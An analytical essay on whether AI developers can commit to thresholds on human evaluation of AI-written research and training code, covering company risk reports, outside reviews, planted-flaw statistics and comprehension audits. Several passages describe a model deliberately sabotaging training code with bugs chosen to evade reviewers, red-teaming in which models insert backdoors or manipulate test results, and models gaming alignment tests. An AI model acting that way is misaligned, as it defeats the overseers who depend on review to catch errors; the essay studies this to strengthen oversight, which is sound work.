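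The argument holds only if AI has passed the threshold in every domain that matters, a much stronger claim that nobody has shown to be true. If even one of those domains is still below the threshold, a commitment made now can still apply there. A domain can also move back below the threshold, because people's ability to evaluate an output depends on their tools. With proof checkers, for example, mathematicians can now safely accept proofs that are far too long to read.

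Critics may reply that chess engines long ago passed the level at which people could judge their moves, and that a developer's promise to pause there would have achieved nothing because nobody was hurt. They are right about chess, which is a good reason not to set one threshold for everything AI does. But chess was safe because games have results and losing one does little harm, and other work may have neither safeguard.

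### Work that only people's judgment certifies

The domains that matter most are those where an error could do serious harm and a person's approval is the main evidence that the work is correct. Two examples are alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, and the code AI companies use to train their models.

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about much of alignment research because it consists of experiments, which scientists have a good record of judging. The conceptual part is harder. Researchers can't safely run an experiment to find out, for instance, whether a model that behaves well in tests would also behave well if it could seize real power, and Carlsmith considers humanity's record in conceptual fields much weaker. In *TASTE*, the study of AI safety proposals, experienced researchers comparing proposals agreed about as often as they would by chance,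 which gives some support to this worry.

Research on making models more capable is easier to evaluate than alignment research, because researchers can often check whether a score went up. AI systems could therefore speed up capabilities research while alignment research is held up by the need for people to judge its results. Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that other sciences have evaluation problems too, which gives companies a commercial reason to solve them. But he warns that the solutions may arrive too late, and that mistakes in those fields may matter less than mistakes in alignment. He hopes AI systems can first automate experimental alignment research and use it to improve the methods for judging the rest.

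Bugs in training code are harder to notice than bugs in a website, where users complain. If the program that scores a model's answers during training has a bug, training continues and the model learns from the wrong scores. Bodkin and colleagues point out that such flaws may be undetectable in the finished model and that fixing them means training it again. The flawed model may also help write the code for its successor. Companies use models internally before they release them, so a threshold that applied only at release would not cover this work.

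People also need to be better evaluators here than in most fields, because a model might sabotage the work on purpose. If reviewers catch 80% of ordinary bugs, a fifth of a model's accidental bugs will get past them. But a model that is trying to get a bug past review, and can predict which kinds reviewers tend to miss, will choose one of those and may succeed nearly every time. The program that beat KataGo won similarly, by searching for the one situation KataGo misjudged. A developer that tested its reviewers only on ordinary bugs would therefore overestimate how far away the threshold is.

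The public evidence can't settle whether AI has passed the threshold in these two domains, partly because no leading AI company has published how many flawed changes its reviewers accept. Neither the critic nor a developer can therefore establish whether AI has passed the threshold where it matters most.

### Withdrawing, exempting or redrawing

The second argument accepts that a commitment could bind, and says that developers would never let it:

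1. Any level a developer names today would cover models already in use.
2. The developer must then withdraw those models, exempt them, or draw the line just above them.
3. Withdrawing them would cost more than a developer will pay.
4. An exemption, or a line drawn to spare current models, restrains nobody.
5. So the developer can't make a commitment that it will keep and that also restrains it.

The first premise again assumes a single level for all of a model's work. If each domain had its own level, a developer would not have to withdraw a model just because nobody can follow its chess moves. Current models will exceed the level in some domains but not others.

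Even where AI outputs already exceed the threshold, the developer has more than three options. It can keep the model in use and change what it accepts on a person's approval alone. For example, it could require a further check, beyond an engineer's approval, before merging AI-written training code. This might slow the company's research considerably, but customers would still have the product.

The fourth premise is partly right. A line just above current models may be in the right place if people can still evaluate those models' work and there is reason to think they won't be able to evaluate the next one's. But a line that moves each time a model reaches it should arouse suspicion. For example, a company might promise to act when its reviewers accept 20% of planted flaws, then argue when they reach 20% that 25% is tolerable because its automatic tests have improved. That argument may be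 plausible, but if the company raises the limit by five points for each of six models, it will end up tolerating 50%.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes to remedy this drift by having developers keep the commitments they would have made years ago. Its example is a hypothetical 2020 commitment to pause if an AI system showed deceptive behavior, broke out of containment in a toy example or acted as an agent to some degree. Since models have now done or nearly done all of these things, the post concludes that companies should pause until safety researchers agree on which safeguards are needed and the companies have put them in place. It argues that this holds even if it's debatable whether models really met the conditions, because a developer should hold back when a system looks potentially dangerous rather than wait for proof.

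That is a good answer, because people who get used to each small step may never object to the total. But nobody wrote the 2020 commitment, so its terms depend on who is imagining it now. People have also learned since 2020 that some of what they would have feared then is manageable. Companies now sell agents for everyday office work, which would have triggered the third condition. Karnofsky warned in 2024 that many of the tests and safeguards people were then working on could look ill-conceived after another year or two of learning. A pause that ends only when safety researchers agree might also never end.

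A developer could get much of the benefit with less guesswork by keeping the promises it actually made. AI companies have published thresholds since 2023, so there is a record of what they did as their models approached those thresholds.

### What developers did as their models approached the line

These thresholds concern what a model can do, not whether people can judge its work, but they are the best available evidence of how a company treats a limit it set for itself.

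In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment paper cited three detailed frameworks, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, all of which provided for a pause. OpenAI said it would not develop a model further if the model still posed "critical" risk after safeguards. Anthropic committed to pausing deployment and development as needed to keep its other promises. Google said it would pause development or deployment, or add further protections, if a model reached a warning level before the safeguards were ready.

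Karnofsky's main example of what he calls a tripwire is a model's ability to coach a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. Testing for this directly would mean having novices build weapons, so developers use easier tasks, such as questions about biology and chemistry. A model that fails these tasks almost certainly can't coach a novice through the real one, but a model that passes them may or may not be able to. Karnofsky therefore recommends a buffer, with safeguards due once tests suggest a model is close to the tripwire rather than once it has clearly reached it.

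Anthropic did something like this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protection against theft of the model and against its use in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company said it had not determined that the model had reached the threshold for these safeguards. It had ruled this out for earlier models but could not do so for Claude Opus 4, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution.

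This is the best case in the record for threshold commitments. Anthropic applied the safeguards before it was sure they were required, and it still released the model. But complying was easy, because the filters covered a narrow range of requests and the company had already built the safeguards. The episode therefore isn't evidence that a developer would accept a duty that slowed its own research.

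The thresholds for AI that automates research have gone less smoothly. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) practiced the kind of assessment that Anthropic's policy might later require in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. They concluded that the risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe was very low but "not fully negligible".

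By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored so high on most of Anthropic's tests of how well a model works on its own that they could no longer show it was safely below the threshold. The company still rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as very low, basing that rating mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company's report did not adequately support this conclusion.

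With the survey, the company is relying on human evaluation again. If the model fails a test, the company has a reason to believe it is below the line, whatever anyone there thinks of the model. When every test is saturated, the company has to ask for the opinions of people who work for it and use the model every day. They may well have been right about Opus 4.6, but outsiders can't easily check an opinion. The review did have some effect, as METR (2026) published an updated version and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the same lines.

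### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Also in February 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy with a third version that no longer promises to slow down or stop on its own if it can't show that the risk is acceptable. In October, Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, included this change among his criticisms of the company. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the change was necessary for flexibility. He argued more broadly that Anthropic can raise industry standards by showing that careful development is possible, and that this works much better if the company is at the frontier. He also listed sacrifices the company had made for safety, such as applying strict filters on biology and supporting a California AI safety law when regulation was unpopular.

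A company that stops alone does lose ground to rivals who may be less careful. Karnofsky had anticipated this and suggested an escape clause, which would let a developer stop honoring its commitments if somebody not bound by them is close to building a more capable model. Under such a clause, the promise remains the default and the developer has to show that the exception applies, which it wouldn't have to do if it dropped the promise altogether. But when several companies are within months of one another, each could invoke the clause almost permanently, and keeping the promise would then differ little from dropping it.

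Anthropic made its promise to pause years in advance, as advocates of early commitments ask, but removed it while its tests for automated research were becoming less reassuring. The overlap doesn't prove that one caused the other. Still, for anyone who wants developers to commit to a threshold on human evaluation, the removal is more worrying than either argument about timing. Karnofsky himself wrote in 2024 that nobody should expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities, and that regulation would eventually have to replace those commitments.

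Companies have sometimes slowed down without a binding promise. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety after a series of incidents in which models misbehaved. This supports Amodei's view that a company can act responsibly while keeping its flexibility. But a threshold commitment is meant for failures that people don't notice, and both companies acted after people had noticed the misbehavior.

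### A threshold that may already have been crossed

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers its models as of mid-July. By then the company had changed its thresholds for the automation of AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz observes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the definitions went from fairly simple to more detailed. This makes it harder for an outsider to tell whether a model near the old threshold in February would be over the new one in August, though a more detailed definition isn't necessarily more lenient and may settle cases that the old wording left open.

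According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary written for security specialists, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It kept the risk from automated research at "low" but was less confident in that rating because its best tests were saturated. It also revised an earlier rating for known chemical and biological weapons after finding a gap in its filters that had gone unnoticed for eleven months.

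A dedicated team maintained the automatic filters, and the company still took most of a year to find the gap. A decline in how well people review code or research would probably be harder to spot, since it produces no error message. But finding out late need not lead to the withdrawal that the retroactivity argument predicts, since Anthropic revised its rating and kept offering its models.

METR reviewed two parts of the August report and reached different conclusions about them. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, the best guess of Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) was that the risk from misaligned models was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and on its training of models to behave well. But they called the report "far from adequate for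 confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

In this light review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic asked for no redactions, and METR says the company's comments led to only small changes in wording and method and did not change the conclusions.

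If models' limited capability is keeping the risk low, a commitment made now isn't too late to prevent the worst outcomes. But that margin of safety is shrinking. Kinniment and colleagues found that the length of the largely software tasks that models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. Being able to complete longer software tasks isn't the same as being able to cause a catastrophe, and nobody knows how much of the first ability would imply the second. Still, a company that relies on its models' limits today will soon need a different argument for safety, and every alternative depends on people, or AI systems they trust, being able to tell whether a model's work and behavior are sound.

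The other review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), went into more depth. Anthropic provided METR with a private version of the report and a large amount of other unpublished data. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

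Critics could cite this as proof that thresholds don't work, since a company may have passed one of its own without saying so. It is also the best available argument for measuring more. A threshold is useful as an early warning only if someone can tell when a company has passed it, and here outside experts with unusual access could say only that the company might have. A commitment about human evaluation would have the same problem unless the developer regularly tested its reviewers and published the results.

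### Researchers' doubts about red lines

Many researchers doubt that anyone can draw a useful line for automated AI research. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, speaking to each for 40 to 60 minutes in August and September 2025. Eleven were current or former employees of leading AI companies, and most of the others were academics. They discussed a possible "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build better AI systems at an accelerating pace, and whether "red lines" would help. The interviewers defined a red line as a limit that should trigger a big response from developers or governments if anyone crosses it.

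Twenty of the 25 participants considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They split on whether regulators should set red lines, but almost all favored measures to make companies more transparent. Bodkin and colleagues quote one participant as saying that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the explosion that people fear.

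The sample is small and probably unusual, because only 25 of the 182 researchers Field and colleagues invited agreed to take part. The interviews also predate the incidents and saturated tests of 2026, which may have changed some minds in either direction.

The objection about concreteness is still serious. "AI must not improve itself without human control" expresses the fear well, but reasonable people could disagree about whether a company had violated it. "A model must not score above 80% on this benchmark" is easy to apply, but a harmless model might score above 80% and a dangerous one below it. A threshold on the share of flawed work that human reviewers accept is somewhat better, because that share is close to what people worry about. It is still imperfect, because reviewers could do well on planted flaws while missing the kind that matters.

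Cotra has a related doubt, which suggests that commitments might come too early. She thinks there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control, and that companies' safety claims are too vague to confirm or refute. A model may score well on alignment tests only because training taught it to do well on those tests. On this view, outsiders can't usefully check compliance with a threshold until there is much more evidence, which Cotra wants published so that other scientists can draw their own conclusions.

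Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to publish figures on how much of their research AI does and how often people intervene. Bodkin and colleagues note that neither company has said what value of any of these figures would make it change course. The figures also don't show whether a person who let an agent carry on understood its work or merely saw that nothing broke.

A company can justify withholding some evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic argued that the information could help other developers move faster, which is a safety argument as well as a commercial one. METR could still publish its overall conclusions freely, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. The question might have remained unresolved even without the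 redactions, because both METR and Anthropic's own researchers were very unsure how to interpret much of the evidence.

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, and 17 of them expected AI companies or governments to increasingly keep the systems best at coding and research for internal use. If they are right, the public will have even less evidence about the models that write training code and propose alignment research, and outside reviewers with access to those models will matter more.

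Karnofsky acknowledges that if-then commitments suit dangers that arrive as a few distinct catastrophes. When harm builds up through many small incidents, he thinks it may be better to notice and react than to commit in advance. This limitation is especially relevant to human evaluation, which seems to be weakening gradually, since nobody can name a day on which review stopped working. But people can react only to what they notice, so a developer that preferred to watch and respond would still have to decide in advance what to measure and how often.

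## How a commitment could be worded and tested

A threshold commitment has to specify something measurable, such as the model's general capability, the evaluators' error rate in one domain, the share of outputs that a person reviews, or the understanding that responsible staff can demonstrate.

### Capability levels and review rates

Developers have the most practice with capability thresholds. OpenAI counts a model as "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI (2026) announced in September that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach this level. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company responded with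 stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model, and monitoring. A developer can therefore define a capability threshold precisely enough to acknowledge that a model has crossed it.

This is harder when the capability is broad. Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 of its policy in February, with a threshold for AI research that referred to AI doubling the rate of progress. Readers pointed out that this could mean twice the progress in AI capabilities or twice the productivity of researchers. A company whose researchers had become twice as productive might have crossed the threshold under the second reading but not the first. Anthropic clarified the definition in version 3.1.

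A capability level's main weakness as a threshold for human evaluation is that it leaves out the evaluator. The same model's code may be too hard for a hurried engineer to judge but not for one who has a week and a good set of tests. The developer also usually chooses the capability tests and how hard to push the model on them, so it could stay under the threshold by testing less thoroughly.

The share of outputs that people review is much easier to measure, because code-hosting services log every review. A floor of 80% would already have been triggered at the software company described earlier, where the share fell to 68%, and the public projects of AI organizations are close to that level. But because a reviewer can click "approve" without reading anything, a high share is weak evidence that people are evaluating the work, although a low share is still good evidence that they aren't. Mitchell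 and colleagues argue that a human in the loop helps only if that person can independently see what is happening in it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) adds that overseers need authority to intervene, relevant skills, willingness to act and a correct picture of the situation.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking how far companies have automated AI research and how this affects oversight. Two of them would make a review-rate commitment harder to game. One is a list of the actions that AI systems may take with each level of human approval, including none. The other uses software to track how much time researchers spend on each activity, including reviewing AI output. A company that approved everything unread would then report a high review rate but almost no reviewing time. Researchers could still spend time on code without understanding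 it, and staff may object to the tracking.

| Wording | What someone measures | Who could measure it | Easiest way to game it | Already triggered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General capability level | The model's test results | The developer, or outside testers with access | Test less thoroughly, or redefine the level | In some domains, such as chess |
| Evaluators' error rate in one domain | The share of planted flaws that reviewers miss | Anyone who can hide flaws from the reviewers | Plant easy flaws | Unknown, because no leading AI company has published its rate |
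| Share of outputs reviewed | Logged reviews | The developer, or anyone for public code | Approve without reading | At some companies, depending on the floor |
| Demonstrated understanding | What staff can explain unaided | Independent auditors | Study just before the audit | Unknown, because nobody has tried the proposed audits |

The error rate is the only one of these that directly measures whether evaluators accept flawed work.

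### What 59 planted flaws can show

A developer could commit to stop merging AI-written training code on human approval alone if a test fails to support the claim that its reviewers miss fewer than 5% of the serious flaws planted in training code. The reviewers would have up to 50 minutes per change and their usual software tests and AI critics. A planted flaw might change the program that scores a model's answers so that an answer gets full marks whenever the scoring test crashes. The 5% and 50-minute figures are only illustrative, and no developer has published such a commitment.

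Suppose the reviewers miss 5% of flaws, and missing one flaw doesn't make them more likely to miss another. Their chance of catching all of *n* flaws is then 0.95ⁿ, which is 5.1% for 58 flaws and 4.8% for 59. Reviewers with a higher miss rate would have an even smaller chance. If the reviewers catch all 59, the developer can therefore claim with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than 5% of flaws.

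If they miss one, the result no longer supports the claim. Catching 58 out of 59 sounds excellent, but at 95% confidence it is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 7.8%. To allow for one miss, the developer needs enough flaws that reviewers with a 5% miss rate would rarely miss as few as one:

0.95ⁿ + *n* × 0.05 × 0.95ⁿ⁻¹ < 0.05.

The smallest *n* that satisfies this is 93, so a single miss adds 34 flaws to the test. Allowing two misses takes 124.

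The developer has to choose the number of flaws and the number of permitted misses before the test begins. Otherwise it could plant 59 flaws and, if reviewers miss one, add 34 more in the hope that they catch all of the new ones. Reviewers with a true miss rate of 5% would pass under that procedure about 7.5% of the time, more than the 5% the developer had promised.

The smallest test is also hard on good reviewers:

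| Misses allowed | Planted flaws needed | Chance of passing if reviewers really miss 1% | Chance of passing if reviewers really miss 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% | 44% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% | 55% |

A team that misses only one flaw in a hundred would fail the shortest test almost half the time. The commitment therefore has to say that failing to show a miss rate below 5% is enough to trigger the consequence, even though the true rate may be lower. A developer that wants fewer false alarms can run a longer test.

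Reviewing 124 flawed changes would take only around 103 hours at 50 minutes each, which is about what contractors took in OpenAI's CriticGPT experiment. Writing flaws that look like ordinary mistakes would probably take more work, and someone has to make sure none reaches a real training run.

The test also needs safeguards against easy passes. Reviewers who reject everything would catch every flaw, so the developer has to report how many sound changes they accept too. Reviewers shouldn't know which changes are part of the test, or they will read those more carefully than usual. The flaws need to differ, because 59 versions of the same bug mostly test whether reviewers know that bug. The developer has to spread the flaws across the people who normally approve training code instead of giving them all to its best reviewer.

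Someone other than the reviewers' managers should decide in advance which flaws count as serious. People will dispute these decisions, as the clinicians' disagreements in Farrow and colleagues' study suggest. If the developer settles the disputes after seeing the results, it can pass the test by declaring that the flaws its reviewers missed weren't serious.

A fixed miss rate can also hide growing harm. If 1,000 seriously flawed changes a year reach reviewers who miss 5% of them, 50 get through. If the developer triples its output and the same share of changes is seriously flawed, 150 get through at the same miss rate. To address this, the developer could also limit the estimated number of serious flaws it merges.

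### Flaws that a capable model would make

The test's main weakness is that planted flaws may be easier to find than the ones a capable model would make. People can only plant flaws they can think of, and the reviewers may well think of them too. A model's own mistakes may depend on how distant parts of a large program interact, and a model trying to sabotage the code would choose the flaws that reviewers are worst at finding.

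One remedy is to have a capable model write the flaws. Chan and colleagues propose something close to this, called oversight red-teaming. A company builds a sealed-off copy of its research environment and instructs or trains a model to sabotage work in it, for example by inserting a backdoor (a hidden way into a program) or manipulating test results. The company then reports the share of these attempts that its oversight systems detect. Bodkin and colleagues object that this mainly tests automated monitoring instead of people's understanding. A company could adapt the test by giving the sabotaged work to its human reviewers. Chan and colleagues don't set a detection rate that a company must reach.

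Chan and colleagues rate the feasibility of this remedy as low to moderate and note that a sealed-off environment is less realistic and may change how the model behaves. If the model doesn't try its hardest, reviewers will look better than they are. Instructing it to sabotage the work also doesn't show how often it would do so on its own.

The developer should report results for easy and hard flaws separately. Suppose reviewers miss 3% of the flaws that people write and 30% of those that a model designs to escape notice. If 10% of the test flaws come from the model, the overall miss rate is 5.7% and the developer exceeds its limit. If 5% do, the overall rate is about 4.4%, and a large enough test would show that the developer had met its limit, even though the reviewers are no better at catching sabotage.

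A company can also check its review process against real mistakes. In what Chan and colleagues call oversight effectiveness retrospectives, it randomly samples AI-written code and analyses, then records how each was reviewed, what defects people later found and when, and how serious they were. If the defects that escaped review differ from the planted ones, the test needs different ones. The method is slow and shows only the defects that somebody eventually noticed. Chan and colleagues also warn that a company's checks may be better at catching human errors than AI errors.

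A method that ecologists use to count animals can help estimate how many flaws nobody has noticed. Two teams inspect the same code separately. Suppose one finds 30 flaws, the other finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. The first team found 18 of the second team's 24, or 75%. If its 30 flaws are also 75% of all the flaws, there are 40 in total. The two teams have found 36 between them, so about 4 remain. The estimate will be too low if both teams overlook the same kinds of flaws, which is likely if they have similar training or use the same AI critic.

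None of this works where people can't tell what counts as a flaw, as with many research proposals. Consistency checks, which look for answers that can't all be correct, help a little there. Fluri and colleagues designed theirs so that every violation is a real error, though they miss many errors. A violation could therefore trigger a commitment, but finding none wouldn't show that the developer was still below its threshold.

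### The Cognitive Integrity Threshold

Lin and colleagues would test people's understanding instead of their error rate. To meet their Cognitive Integrity Threshold, the minimum understanding that oversight requires, a person in a particular role must be able to do three things:

- check an output beyond whether it sounds plausible
- reconstruct the reasoning behind it under time pressure
- recognize when the work should stop or go to someone else.

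Strength in one of these can't make up for failure in another. A doctor who can reconstruct a diagnosis but never notices that a crucial test is missing would fall below the threshold. Lin and colleagues don't expect people to be able to do all the work by hand. Programmers need not remember a language's syntax, but they must know what a program assumes and how it can fail.

Lin and colleagues recommend periodic checks without AI help. A programmer might have to diagnose a planted bug, and a doctor might review a patient's chart that contains a planted error. This proposal therefore overlaps with the error-rate wording. If people fall below the threshold, the organization should redesign how they work with the AI system, narrow their role, add a second review, or give the responsibility to people who can handle it, so that the person who signs off isn't there mainly to take the blame.

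Lin and colleagues also claim that oversight tends to collapse suddenly once understanding falls too low. As long as the AI system is usually right, nobody notices that the people supervising it have lost track. When something unusual happens, they can't work out which assumption failed. This plausibly explains why a decline would go unnoticed, but Lin and colleagues give no measurement of where the collapse would begin. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which developers who learned a new software library with AI help understood it less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. These results support the claim that understanding declines, but not that it declines suddenly. If the decline is gradual, any pass mark is a policy choice.

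Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their threshold is abstract and say this lets each field fill in the details. A developer could sincerely adopt the threshold without knowing whether its staff had passed it. Bodkin and colleagues try to supply a procedure for finding out.

### How a comprehension audit works

In a comprehension audit, independent experts question the people responsible for a piece of AI research. The unit of audit is a "contribution", meaning work that changes the company's products or beliefs, such as a completed experiment or a new dataset used in training. A contribution can include many pull requests or hundreds of agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted its results has to answer for all of it, no matter how much AI did.

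1. **Selection.** Auditors choose some contributions at random and others because of warning signs, such as a jump in the amount of code with few review comments. They study the code and records without telling the team. They may then drop a contribution that looks well understood or low in risk, but not one they drew at random.
2. **Unaided explanation.** The team gets short notice of a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes. Its members explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display material but not to analyze it or compose answers. No single person has to know everything, but somebody has to be able to explain each important aspect.
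3. **Grading.** The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. They expect deep understanding of the design, the code and the process, and good familiarity with the findings and their analysis. One critical gap is enough for a failure.
4. **Pause.** After a failure, the company stops developing the contribution and holds back any release that depends on it, including releases for internal use, until the team has fixed the problem and the auditors have confirmed this. The team can appeal to a review board, but the pause stays in force in the meantime.
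5. **Escalation.** If a unit fails repeatedly or a critical system is involved, the unit loses its authority to release anything. The company also has to withdraw the affected releases and add safeguards.

Bodkin and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional case that they had Claude Fable draft. A team has built a program that runs many training experiments and automatically passes the best-scoring model to other teams. The team leader explains the design well and says the program leaves out any run that stops early. The auditor asks to see that step in the code. The program instead fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so a run could win on tests it never took. Nobody present knows whether this has happened, and the team fails the audit. A person had reviewed every pull request, so a commitment based on the review rate would not have been triggered.

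In a second fictional case, an engineer gets a strange benchmark result, reruns the test, gets a normal result and reports only the second. When the auditor asks what justified leaving out the first, the engineer admits having no good answer. The team still passes because the engineer understands what was done and sees the weakness when questioned. Bodkin and colleagues treat the omission as an error of scientific judgment, to be handled with recommendations. Staff can therefore pass by understanding what they did even if the work is wrong, so a commitment based only on audits would let through mistakes that the staff could describe accurately.

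The number of audits needed can be calculated the same way as the number of planted flaws. If a quarter of contributions would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance. If 17 audits all pass, they rule out a failure rate above about 16%, at 95% confidence. Random audits on this scale can detect that a company is broadly losing track of its work, but they will often miss the problem if it is confined to a single team.

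### Costs, and knowledge that nobody has

Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take about three months, 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of company staff time, not counting the auditors' training and access. That is about 45 auditor hours and 7 staff hours per audit. The staff time is small for a leading AI company, but auditors who can question its researchers as equals are scarce, and a pause could cost far more than the audit.

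Nobody has yet run such a pilot, and the grading standards are untested. Bodkin and colleagues hope two auditors grading separately would agree at least 90% of the time. This may be optimistic, since the two annotators in Im's study often disagreed about whether an agent had followed a written policy. The auditors may also depend on the company for money or future access. Bodkin and colleagues would prefer that companies not choose their own auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to give outside evaluators access much like an employee's, but neither agreement includes testing what the company's staff understand.

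Chan and colleagues consider the surveys of high-stakes decisions, the time tracking and the permission lists the easiest oversight metrics to start with, and the retrospectives the hardest. They expect companies to resist publishing defect rates, and suggest sharing sensitive figures only with auditors or governments. Those auditors or governments could still check a commitment, but the public would have to trust them.

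A deeper objection is that some of the required knowledge doesn't exist. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) argues that no human could completely understand a fully accurate explanation of certain AI decisions. For example, an engineer could in principle rewrite a neural network as a very long list of "if" statements, but people could read the list without understanding it. If a commitment required complete understanding, every developer would already have broken it.

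Overseers may not need complete understanding. According to *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026), how much understanding is adequate depends on who needs it, what they need to understand and why. An engineer can know that a scoring program is correct without knowing why the trained model behaves as it does. So Bodkin and colleagues don't expect staff to explain a model's internal workings or to understand deep learning better than the rest of the industry does.

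This makes the audit feasible but leaves out a danger. A team might explain a change to the training method perfectly and still not know that it had made the model deceptive. Audits and planted flaws can test whether people understand the training code and can check it, but the developer needs separate evidence about the model that the code produces.

### Terms to settle in advance

A commitment on human evaluation has to specify at least eight terms. The middle column below gives example wording for each, and the last column gives the nearest published proposal.

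| Term | Illustrative wording for training code | Nearest published proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | AI-written changes to code that trains a model or scores its answers | Lin and colleagues set thresholds by domain and role |
| Evaluator | A random sample of the engineers who normally approve these changes | Bodkin and colleagues question the people responsible for the work |
| Aids | The usual software tests and one AI critic, identified by version | Bodkin and colleagues allow AI only for finding and displaying material |
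| Time | Up to 50 minutes per change | Bodkin and colleagues suggest a ninety-minute meeting |
| Error rate | Under 5% of serious planted flaws missed, at 95% confidence, with at least 90% of sound changes accepted | Chan and colleagues would measure detection but set no limit |
| Consequence | No merging on human approval alone | Bodkin and colleagues pause dependent releases |
| Date of retest | Every three months, and before a new model writes training code | Lin and colleagues recommend periodic checks without fixing an interval |
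| Replacement method | Merge only changes that pass a stated independent check | None of the three proposals names one |

If a developer leaves any of these open, it can meet the commitment by changing that term. For instance, it could give reviewers a whole day per change during the test and ten minutes afterwards. If the commitment doesn't name the AI critic's version, the developer could also switch critics, and a result obtained with one critic is weak evidence of how the reviewers would do with another.

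Reviewers have to be retested more often as models improve faster. By METR's measure, models' time horizons double every few months, so the results of a yearly test could be badly out of date before the next one. Each result should also expire on a fixed date, so that a developer can't keep relying on a good score by postponing the next test.

The replacement method is the hardest term to fill in. In mathematics, a proof checker can do most of the checking. For a scoring program, engineers could run the old and new versions on answers whose correct scores they already know, and hold back the change until they can explain every difference. For other training code there may be no such check. The developer must then promise not to merge these changes until it has one. That promise would slow its work, and it will be tempted to break it.

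The easiest replacement for human reviewers is another AI model. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI has already given other models a significant role in supervising Astra's training. A commitment could permit an AI reviewer if it passed the same planted-flaw test as the people it replaced. The flaws would have to come from people or unrelated models, because a reviewer built from the same model as the author may overlook the same mistakes.
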